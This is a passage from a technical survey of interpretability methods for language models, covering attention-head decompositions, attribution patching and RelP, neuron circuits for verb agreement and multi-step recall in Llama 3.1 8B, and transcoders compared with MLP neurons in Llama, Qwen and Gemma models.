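Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads and neurons by a factor between 1.1 and 2. This raised accuracy in some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general ability to write code. The improvement shows that the models already computed a usable signal. It is weaker evidence that the faulty components caused the errors, because strengthening the correct signal would also help if that signal had been too weak. None of the seven models is a Llama 3 or Qwen model.

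### Splitting heads into smaller units

An attention head can perform several unrelated operations and can share an operation with other heads. This is the attention version of superposition. For example, earlier studies found that a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" also helps write acronyms. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them.

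Researchers can look for smaller units by training a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the summed output of all heads in a layer from a few active features. Many of these features are dead, meaning they never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the attention output being concentrated in relatively few directions. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output's effective rank, a measure of how many directions the data uses, is about 60% of the full width, compared with about 90% for the MLP output. Keeping the strongest 39.1% of directions in the attention output prevents over 99% of the increase in loss that removing the output would cause, while the MLP output needs 95.3% of its directions to reach the same level.

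Features initialized in random directions therefore often point in directions along which the data hardly varies. Wang and colleagues instead initialized them in directions along which the data does vary, and changed training to update only active features. In an autoencoder with a million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%. They acknowledge that it is still unresolved whether low rank causes dead features.

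An autoencoder of this kind describes what attention wrote, but not which tokens it came from. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues developed, replaces the whole attention sublayer with many tiny heads. Each one reads a single direction $w_v$ and writes a single direction $w_o$:

$$z_t^{h} = \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}^{h}\,(w_v^{h}\cdot \hat x_j), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 128} z_t^{h}\, w_o^{h}$$

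About 32,000 such heads were trained for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and only the 128 with the largest $z$ are active at any token. Each term in the sum over $j$ is the contribution of one earlier token to a head's output.

On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads do the same for 62. These heads look more like a collection of rules than like the circles that Feucht and colleagues found after addition, but they act at an earlier step, when the model moves the inputs.

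Lorsa is still far from a full account of a layer. Its replacement for one Llama-3.1-8B attention sublayer has about 512 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole original layer. Groups of 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights, so the heads aren't fully independent. Most of them were also inactive, a problem that Wang and colleagues' method later reduced. To estimate how well people could describe the heads, He and colleagues had a language model explain and predict the heads' activity, but only in Pythia-160M. The scores were about as good as those of sparse autoencoders.

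Some units also span more than one layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer.

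The same notes describe why heads attend where they do as the main unsolved problem. Most circuit tracing avoids it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that graphs built from transcoders keep the original attention patterns fixed and so don't explain them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by splitting each score into contributions from pairs of features. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features with strengths $f_a$ and $f'_b$ and directions $d_a$ and $d_b$, then, apart from the rotations and the scaling,

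$$q_t^\top k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, f'_b\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

For an induction head, a large term would pair the feature "the current token is Harry" at the second "Harry" with the feature "the previous token was Harry" at "Potter". If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features.

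## Attributing an output to individual MLP neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, a five-word sentence produces about 2.3 million neuron activations. Patching each one separately for 300 pairs of sentences would take 688 million forward passes. Attribution takes two unpatched forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 900 passes in total.

### The first-order estimate

Let $m(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one neuron's activation $a$. Patching changes the activation by $\Delta = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}$. If $m$ is smooth, its Taylor expansion gives the effect as

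$$m(a_{\text{old}}+\Delta) - m(a_{\text{old}}) = \Delta\, m'(a_{\text{old}}) + \tfrac12 \Delta^2\, m''(a_{\text{old}}) + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. The largest omitted term grows with the square of the change in activation, so the estimate is least reliable for neurons whose activations differ most between the two prompts. For attention heads, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding the second-order term only where a reliability score indicates that the first-order estimate may be unreliable.

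*AtP* (2024) describes two situations in which the first-order estimate misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If a head gives a token 99.9% of its attention, the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's score is only 0.001, so the estimated effect is close to zero. But a patch that lowers the score by 10 would reduce the weight to about 4%.

The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the right answer's logit by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.4 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.6. If the gradient overestimates that reduction as 2.0, attribution gives the neuron a score of zero.

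### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with the average gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one:

$$\Delta \int_0^1 m'(a_{\text{old}} + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m'\!\left(a_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{i}{n}\Delta\right)$$

For a single neuron, the integral equals the patching effect exactly. In the earlier invented example, the output was 0.3 times the activation but never exceeded 0.35. As the activation rises from 0.5 to 2.0, the gradient is 0.3 for the first 44% of the path and zero afterwards. The integral is therefore 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.44, or 0.2, which is the true effect. The first-order estimate was 0.45, and approximating the integral with a ten-step sum gives 0.18.

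Calculating this path separately for each neuron would take more compute than patching. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, which can cover all neurons only if many of them move along their paths at the same time. Each neuron's gradient then also reflects the changes in the others, so its score is no longer exact.

### RelP on a single gated neuron

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass but changes how that pass treats nonlinear operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, RelP treats parts of each operation as constants:

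| Operation | Forward pass | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i / r$ | Hold the root mean square $r$ constant |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | Hold the factor $\sigma(z)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_{tj} v_j$ | Hold the attention weights $a_{tj}$ constant |
| Gate times up value | $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u$ | Halve the gradient to each factor |

A component's score is the change in its activation multiplied by this modified gradient. Arora and colleagues used the attention rule, so their scores don't explain why a head attends where it does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the rule in their tests.

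In a simplified example, a neuron's input is a stream vector with only two coordinates, (3, 4). The vector's root mean square is 3.54, so normalization with scales of 1 gives (0.85, 1.13). The gate vector weights only the first coordinate and gives a gate value of 2, while the up vector weights only the second and gives an up value of 1.5. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.64.

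To divide this activation between the two coordinates, we multiply each value by its gradient. With $\sigma$ held constant, the gradient for the gate value is 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32, and multiplying by 2 gives 2.64. The up value also gets 2.64. The total is twice the activation because we assign the whole product to each factor. We correct this by halving the gradients, which gives each factor 1.32. If we also hold the root mean square constant, the two coordinates of the stream get these same amounts.

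Ordinary gradients give 1.14 for the first coordinate and −1.14 for the second. These values must sum to zero because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalized vector. The negative value is correct for tiny changes, since increasing the second coordinate shrinks the normalized first one. But it is misleading for larger changes, because setting the second coordinate to zero would silence the neuron.

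RelP also fails to reproduce the effect of patching in this example. Setting either coordinate to zero removes the full 2.64, while RelP assigns 1.32 to each. Its rules make the contributions add up to the output, which patching effects don't have to do. RelP scores are therefore better for ranking components than for measuring their effects.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method against real patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "After Tom and Mary went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The table shows the correlation of each estimate with the patching results.

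| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, MLP outputs | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP performed worst on Qwen2-7B, which has the same layer design as Qwen2.5-7B. Its scores had a correlation of 0.622 with the patching effects, which accounts for only 39% of the variation in those effects. The test also compared whole MLP outputs, so it doesn't measure how accurate the scores of single neurons are.

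### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used attribution to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb form that matches the subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", not "has". Changing "secretaries" to "secretary" gives a second prompt whose answer is "has", even though the noun closest to the verb, "cars", is plural. The benchmark has four types of sentence: the subject comes directly before the verb, a phrase separates them, a clause separates them, or both are inside a relative clause.

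For each type, the researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They treated the same neuron at two tokens as two separate units. Then they set all other units to their average activations and tested the model on 40 held-out pairs, using the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one as the measure $m$. The two evaluation scores are

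$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit active, $\overline{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves 0.85, completeness is 0.1. Despite its name, a perfect completeness score is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should still produce the behaviour.

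With RelP, about 200 of these units were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more units, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP's advantage seems to depend on the size of the components. On a benchmark for tracing connections between whole MLPs and attention heads in Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as a version of plain attribution patching.

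A person could read through a list of 200 neurons, but a diagram of the connections between neurons would be too large to read. Starting from the 1,000 strongest units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### Measuring before the down projection

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found the same ratio in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier studies often used output coordinates as the "neurons" they compared with learned features, which made neurons look much less suitable for circuits than they are.

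The difference comes from the down projection, in which the MLP adds up its neurons' down vectors. If a single neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, that information is one number before the down projection. Afterwards, it is spread over the 4,096 entries of the neuron's down vector and mixed with the contributions of all other neurons. If those entries were equal in size, it would take about 3,686 of them to preserve 90% of the vector's squared length.

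### How the circuit is spread over the layers

Arora and colleagues list the 100 highest-scoring units for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as the one about the secretaries. They found these units with integrated gradients. Because some neurons appear at more than one token, the list contains 91 different neurons. Counting the units by layer and token gives the following distribution:

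| Layers | Subject ("secretaries") | Preposition ("near") | Last noun ("cars") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–17 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 18–23 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| 24–27 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| 28–31 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 |

Middle layers process the subject's grammatical number at the subject, and late layers then use it at the last noun to choose the verb. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. The neuron with the highest score, 11158 in layer 30, activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

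Layer 31 has the most units, 19 of the 100, while layer 15 has three, so even a perfect account of one layer would cover only a small part of this circuit. Arora and colleagues describe neuron activations as more evenly spread across layers than the other representations they tested. They are more evenly spread than MLP outputs, whose highest scores are mostly in the last two layers, but more than half of the units in this list are still in the last four.

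### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues traced 50 questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that require an intermediate step. For example, to answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to identify Texas before it can name Austin. Because the researchers had no second prompt for comparison, they multiplied each activation by its modified gradient. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it.

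For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. An earlier project had used a language model to write a description of each neuron, and the researchers picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially relevant. They sorted these into six groups:

| Group | Layers of its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
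| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 |

The intermediate step, Texas, corresponds to a group of two neurons. Neuron 10965 in layer 6 has a negative activation here, and neuron 3093 in layer 21 has a positive one. To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the group represents the state and not the answer, since the model still carried out the last step, from state to capital. But the test changed both neurons together, so it doesn't show whether the one in layer 6 works through the one in layer 21.

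Changing the other groups also altered the top answer, except for the six-neuron "State" group. The "Say a capital" group includes neuron 8079 in layer 23. Changing only this neuron's activation, within a range from zero to twice its normal value, made the state the top answer instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

The circuit looks tidier than it is because Arora and colleagues kept only 23 neurons, 9% of those found, and chose them because their descriptions fitted. They also chose a separate steering factor for each group. The threshold applied only to positive contributions, so the circuit leaves out neurons that contributed negatively to the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

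They also removed 12 neurons by hand, each in a different layer from 2 to 23, because these neurons were active in every dataset and at many tokens. That makes sense for explaining the answer to one question, but in an account of a whole layer, a neuron that contributes to nearly every prediction may matter more than one that responds to Texas.

### What the small number of neurons leaves out

The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit cannot generate a sentence on their own. All attention heads still run, and the neurons outside the circuit are fixed at their average activations. These averages preserve what the test sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb next, and remove mainly the subject's number. The measure is also narrow. It compares only two verb forms, so it would not change if the model gave an unrelated word a higher probability than both.

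When Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to zero instead of their mean values, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still outperformed integrated gradients. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on mean ablation, although circuit size may.

Ordinary text rarely comes in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only one sentence from each pair, with zero as the baseline activation. Circuits of neuron activations were again considerably smaller than circuits of the other representations. The search therefore works without a matched sentence, but the sentences still came from the same templates, so circuits found this way may not work on ordinary text.

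### A check on natural sentences in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested an agreement circuit on natural sentences in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model whose MLPs have no gate. They used RelP only to suggest candidate neurons, which they then tested by intervention. Integrated gradients agreed with RelP on 44 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons. Scoring neurons with or without a matched sentence gave the same top 50 in the same order.

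The final circuit has one attention head and 18 neurons, with no more than four neurons in any layer. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns at the subject position. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the last token, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 affect the choice of verb. Five of these eight reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating all five increased that preference by 24.7%.

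The researchers measured this preference as a difference in log probability, which was normally 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76, and they call this 78% loss the circuit's necessity. Copying in the circuit's activations from the matched sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value, and they call this percentage the circuit's sufficiency. The head alone scored 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, which means that much of the result doesn't require identifying any neurons.

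| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, but sufficiency fell to 42% when the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that determine the verb form may depend on the last token being a noun. The Wikipedia results are encouraging because they show that the circuit handles agreement in natural text, but the researchers selected those sentences for agreement and wrote a matched version of each by hand. The results don't show what the neurons do on the many tokens where no verb has to agree with a subject.

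Finding this circuit also required several judgement calls. The researchers added some candidates using other methods and removed three neurons that had little effect. They left out the layer 0 MLP at the subject because ablating it disrupted the model's predictions in general. They suggest that this MLP may create the number information that the circuit only passes on, in which case the circuit starts after one of the most important steps.

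The circuit also differs between models with the same design. Yao and colleagues took ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and estimated how many neurons at the subject each model needed to reach 50% on both measures. In the eight runs without training problems, the final number ranged from 6 to 58, and the layer containing the most important attention head varied. In one of the two runs with problems, the number was 255. A list of agreement neurons from Llama 3.1 8B is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons Qwen2.5-7B uses for the same task and which layers they are in.

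## Replacing a layer's MLP with a transcoder

The 28 addition neurons and the agreement circuit each explain what MLPs do on one kind of prompt. Transcoders are the main attempt to explain what an MLP does on all text. A transcoder is a wide replacement for the MLP that computes nearly the same output from the same input but uses only a few dozen of its units at each token. If we know what each of those units responds to and what it adds to the output, we can explain the MLP's output at that token.

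### Encoder, sparsity step and decoder

Let $x$ be the MLP's input and $y$ its output. The transcoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one unit, called a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction $e_i$, which determines what feature $i$ responds to. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, which the feature adds to the transcoder's output, scaled by $z_i$.

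The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. If $\sigma$ is TopK, it keeps only the $k$ largest. For example, if four features have values of 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.9 and $k$ is 2, the output is $3.1\,d_2 + 1.4\,d_3$ plus the constant. JumpReLU, the usual alternative, keeps each feature's value if it is above a threshold learned for that feature, so the number of active features varies from token to token.

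To train a transcoder, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, record $x$ and $y$ at each token, and minimize the average of $\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2$. A transcoder that uses JumpReLU also needs a penalty on the number of active features in this objective. The language model's weights don't change. With 131,072 features, a transcoder for one MLP of Llama 3 8B has about nine features for each neuron in the MLP and 1.07 billion weights, six times as many as the MLP.

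A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form as a transcoder but reconstructs its own input. An SAE trained on the MLP's output might show that the output represents "plural subject", but not which property of the MLP's input led to that. A transcoder feature connects a direction in the MLP's input with a direction in its output. This also makes features in different layers easy to connect, because each pair has a single virtual weight, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.

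### Labelling features and testing the labels

Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and listing the tokens whose logits its decoder direction raises most. With 131,072 features per layer, they usually have a language model do this. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) gave 40 excerpts per feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens highlighted. The excerpts covered each feature's whole range of activations, not only the strongest.

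The same model then tested each label on new excerpts, half of them with the feature active:

- **Detection:** decide from the label whether the feature is active in an excerpt.
- **Fuzzing:** decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Simulation:** predict the activation at every token. The score is the correlation with the real values.

In Llama 3.2 1B, transcoders scored higher than SAEs on detection accuracy (79.4% vs. 71.7%), fuzzing accuracy (85.7% vs. 77.2%) and simulation score (0.44 vs. 0.34). Substituting a transcoder into the model raised the loss by 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for an SAE.

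These were skip transcoders, which add a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. Paulo and colleagues also trained plain transcoders, which lack this term, on Pythia-160M. The plain transcoders' feature labels were nearly as good, but the loss increased by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs and 0.73% for skip transcoders. The lower loss therefore depends on the linear term, and no feature label describes what that term contributes.

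All three tests measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature has the effect its label suggests, researchers have to change its activation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did this in Qwen3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at "is", even in Qwen3-8B, which often answered "a" when the right word was "an". Multiplying the activations of these features by five considerably raised the probability of "an" on the prompts the model had got wrong, while multiplying those of random active features did not help.

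When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore seem to act largely through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Changing the "accountant" features had almost no effect when the right word was "a", so the test supports their label only for part of their use.

### Transcoders for Llama and Qwen

Anyone can download transcoders for several models closely related to the two models. Llama Scope, a collection from the OpenMOSS team, includes transcoders of two sizes for Llama-3.1-8B. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set that researchers at Meta trained, which covers every MLP of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used cover Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

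| Model | Features per MLP | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Llama Scope) | 32,768 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Llama Scope) | 131,072 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 131,072 | 128 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 164,000 | 44 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the averages for Llama Scope at layer 21 and for Qwen3-8B at layer 24. The 128 in Meta's set is a fixed limit.

Zhao and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with transcoders and graphed how active features influenced one another at each step of a written solution. A classifier then predicted whether each step was correct from the shape of its graph, such as the number of features and the density of connections. Its AUROC was 0.92 on arithmetic steps and 0.70 on school word problems, compared with 0.76 and 0.63 for the best method without transcoders. The graphs evidently contain information about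 errors, but because the classifier uses only their shape, its results don't show whether any single feature has the right label.

In one case, the model had to negate 41 but computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers increased the activation of a feature for multiplication, the model correctly computed −1 × 41 = −41.

Zhao and colleagues removed from their training data the activations at the special token that begins a text, because these activations made training unstable. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on Qwen3-8B-Base and left out tokens with extremely long vectors, almost all of which were first tokens. These transcoders therefore don't learn the MLP output that creates massive activations.

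### Rebuilding the output and preserving the prediction

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. A perfect copy scores 0, and a substitute that always gives the average scores 1. To measure whether the model still makes the same predictions, researchers put the substitute into the model and compute the KL divergence

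$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the probabilities of token $v$ in the original and the altered model.

FVU and KL divergence can rank two substitutes in opposite orders. Suppose an MLP's output has two independent coordinates. One has a variance of 99 but no effect on later layers. The other has a variance of 1 and determines whether the model gives the first of two possible tokens a probability of 90% or 10%. A substitute that copies the large coordinate and replaces the small one with its average has an FVU of only 1%. If the model then gives each token a probability of 50%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37. A substitute that copies the small coordinate and replaces the large one with its average has an FVU of 99% and a KL divergence of 0.

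Real transcoders show a milder version of this. The table gives Shabalin and Piotrowski's figures for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model with gated MLPs. The Gemma Scope transcoders are from Google's own collection. The last column shows how closely the transcoder's derivative matches the MLP's.

| Transcoder | Active features | FVU | KL | Derivative match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 16.6% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
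| Standard | 32 | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Started from neuron directions | 32 | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| Gemma Scope, sparser | 47 | 15.6% | 4.59 | 0.20 |
| Gemma Scope, denser | 154 | 10.6% | 1.23 | 0.30 |

With 32 active features, starting from neuron directions worsened the reconstruction but improved the predictions. The sparser Gemma Scope transcoder has a low FVU but by far the highest KL divergence. Its FVU isn't strictly comparable with those of the first three, because Gemma Scope transcoders predict the output after an additional normalization.

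Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the MLP could serve as its own sparse substitute. At each token they kept the neurons with the largest activations, up to 128, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B this did badly at first, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map to correct the output $y_k$ of the remaining neurons:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + b$$

With this correction, the pruned MLPs preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their FVU was still much higher. The researchers found the same pattern in other models. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

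The comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained to reduce the KL divergence directly, as well as the FVU, while the standard transcoders were trained only to reproduce the MLP's outputs. A similar correction might also improve the transcoders' predictions.

### Features that match single neurons

Many transcoder features turn out to be close copies of neurons. To compare the two, Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to reduce a neuron's gate vector $g$ and up vector $u$ to a single reading direction. Large activations mostly occur when the gate value is positive, and SiLU then changes it little. The activation is approximately

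$$(g^\top x)(u^\top x) = \tfrac14\Big[\big((g+u)^\top x\big)^2 - \big((g-u)^\top x\big)^2\Big]$$

A large positive activation therefore requires a large component along $g+u$, and a large negative activation requires one along $g-u$. The researchers treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with one of these directions and its decoder direction meets the same threshold with that neuron's down vector. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space almost never have a cosine similarity this high.

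| At a cosine threshold of 0.6 | Llama-3.1-8B, 32,768 features | Llama-3.1-8B, 131,072 features | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 21 | 21 | 24 |
| Neuron features | 13,000 | 21,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of all features | 39.4% | 16.2% | 9.3% |
| Share of activations | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.6% |

Neuron features are a minority of features but account for more than half of the activations, because they are active much more often. These shares are lower in other layers and with a stricter threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, using the smaller transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, neuron features made up 24% of the active features in the first half of the model's layers and 34% in the second half. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 42% and 52%.

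Neuron features are also common in circuits. In traces of Qwen3-8B's predictions that kept the 100 most influential features per token, neuron features made up 32% of the features in the first third of the layers, 60% in the middle third and 53% in the last. The 63 addition features in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that closely resemble neurons are another example.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron, counting the neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest. The feature is therefore not an exact copy of the neuron, and the transcoder may select a more specific part of what the neuron responds to.

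### Comparing local derivatives

A transcoder can match the MLP's output on ordinary text but compute it differently. Suppose two coordinates of the input are always equal in ordinary text, and the MLP copies the first while the transcoder copies the second. Their outputs are identical on all such text, so FVU and KL divergence are both zero. But if a researcher changes only the first coordinate, the MLP's output changes and the transcoder's does not.

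The derivative reveals the difference. For the MLP, it is a matrix $J$ whose entries state how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder it is simply

$$J_{\text{tc}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^\top$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each matrix as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors. In the example, the derivatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the similarity is 0.

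In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all other features together reached about 0.05. The other features help rebuild the output but contribute almost nothing to matching how the MLP responds to small changes.

No sparse substitute can reach a similarity of 1. With 50 active features, $J_{\text{tc}}$ covers at most 50 independent input directions. If the MLP responded equally to all 2,560 directions in Gemma 3 4B, the highest possible similarity would be $\sqrt{50/2560}$, or 0.14. Real MLPs respond more to some directions than to others, so the limit is higher. A fairer comparison uses the same number of the MLP's own neurons, which scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in late layers. The test also measures only the effects of very small changes, whereas switching off a feature is a large change.

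### Retraining with another random seed

If a transcoder finds the properties that an MLP represents, training it again from different random weights should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, differing only in random seed. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a matching feature, with cosine similarity above 0.7 in both directions.

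| Features | Stable features | Neuron features | Both | Stable features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| about 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only roughly doubled the number of stable features. In the widest one, 2% of the features were stable, and more than 86% of the activations came from features that the other transcoder did not reproduce. The 22,000 stable features are close in number to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, but fewer than half of them matched a neuron.

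Many features also stayed close to their starting directions during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, the median similarity between a non-neuron feature's encoder and its random starting direction was 0.48, compared with about 0.02 typically for two unrelated directions in this space. Neuron features kept almost no similarity to their starting directions.

These results depend on how the transcoder was trained. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,144 features had about 67,000 stable features, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they represent. Most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder had also rotated well away from their starting directions.

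Features can also be unstable for a harmless reason. If an MLP represents a quantity on a circle, one transcoder might place its features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and another at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The two would share no features at a threshold of 0.8, but both would describe the same circle. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility but do not test it.

### What single neurons and features can detect

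Sparse probing tests how well a few units can identify a property. For each task, such as recognizing the language or sentiment of a text, the researcher chooses the units whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples and trains a small classifier on them. Across 113 tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better than transcoder features:

| Average AUROC | Neurons | Transcoder features |
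|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 unit | 0.883 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 units | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 unit | 0.876 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 units | 0.921 | 0.900 |

The Llama figures use the smaller Llama Scope transcoders. With one unit, neurons did better on 79 of the 113 tasks in Llama, and features did better on 15. In Qwen3-8B, neurons did better on 83 and features on 13. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because another table in the paper shows Llama's neurons ahead by only 0.011 with one unit.

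Transcoders did better at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, using excerpts with only one of the two words as negative examples. In layer 0, the average AUROC was 0.988 for the best single feature and 0.891 for the best single neuron.

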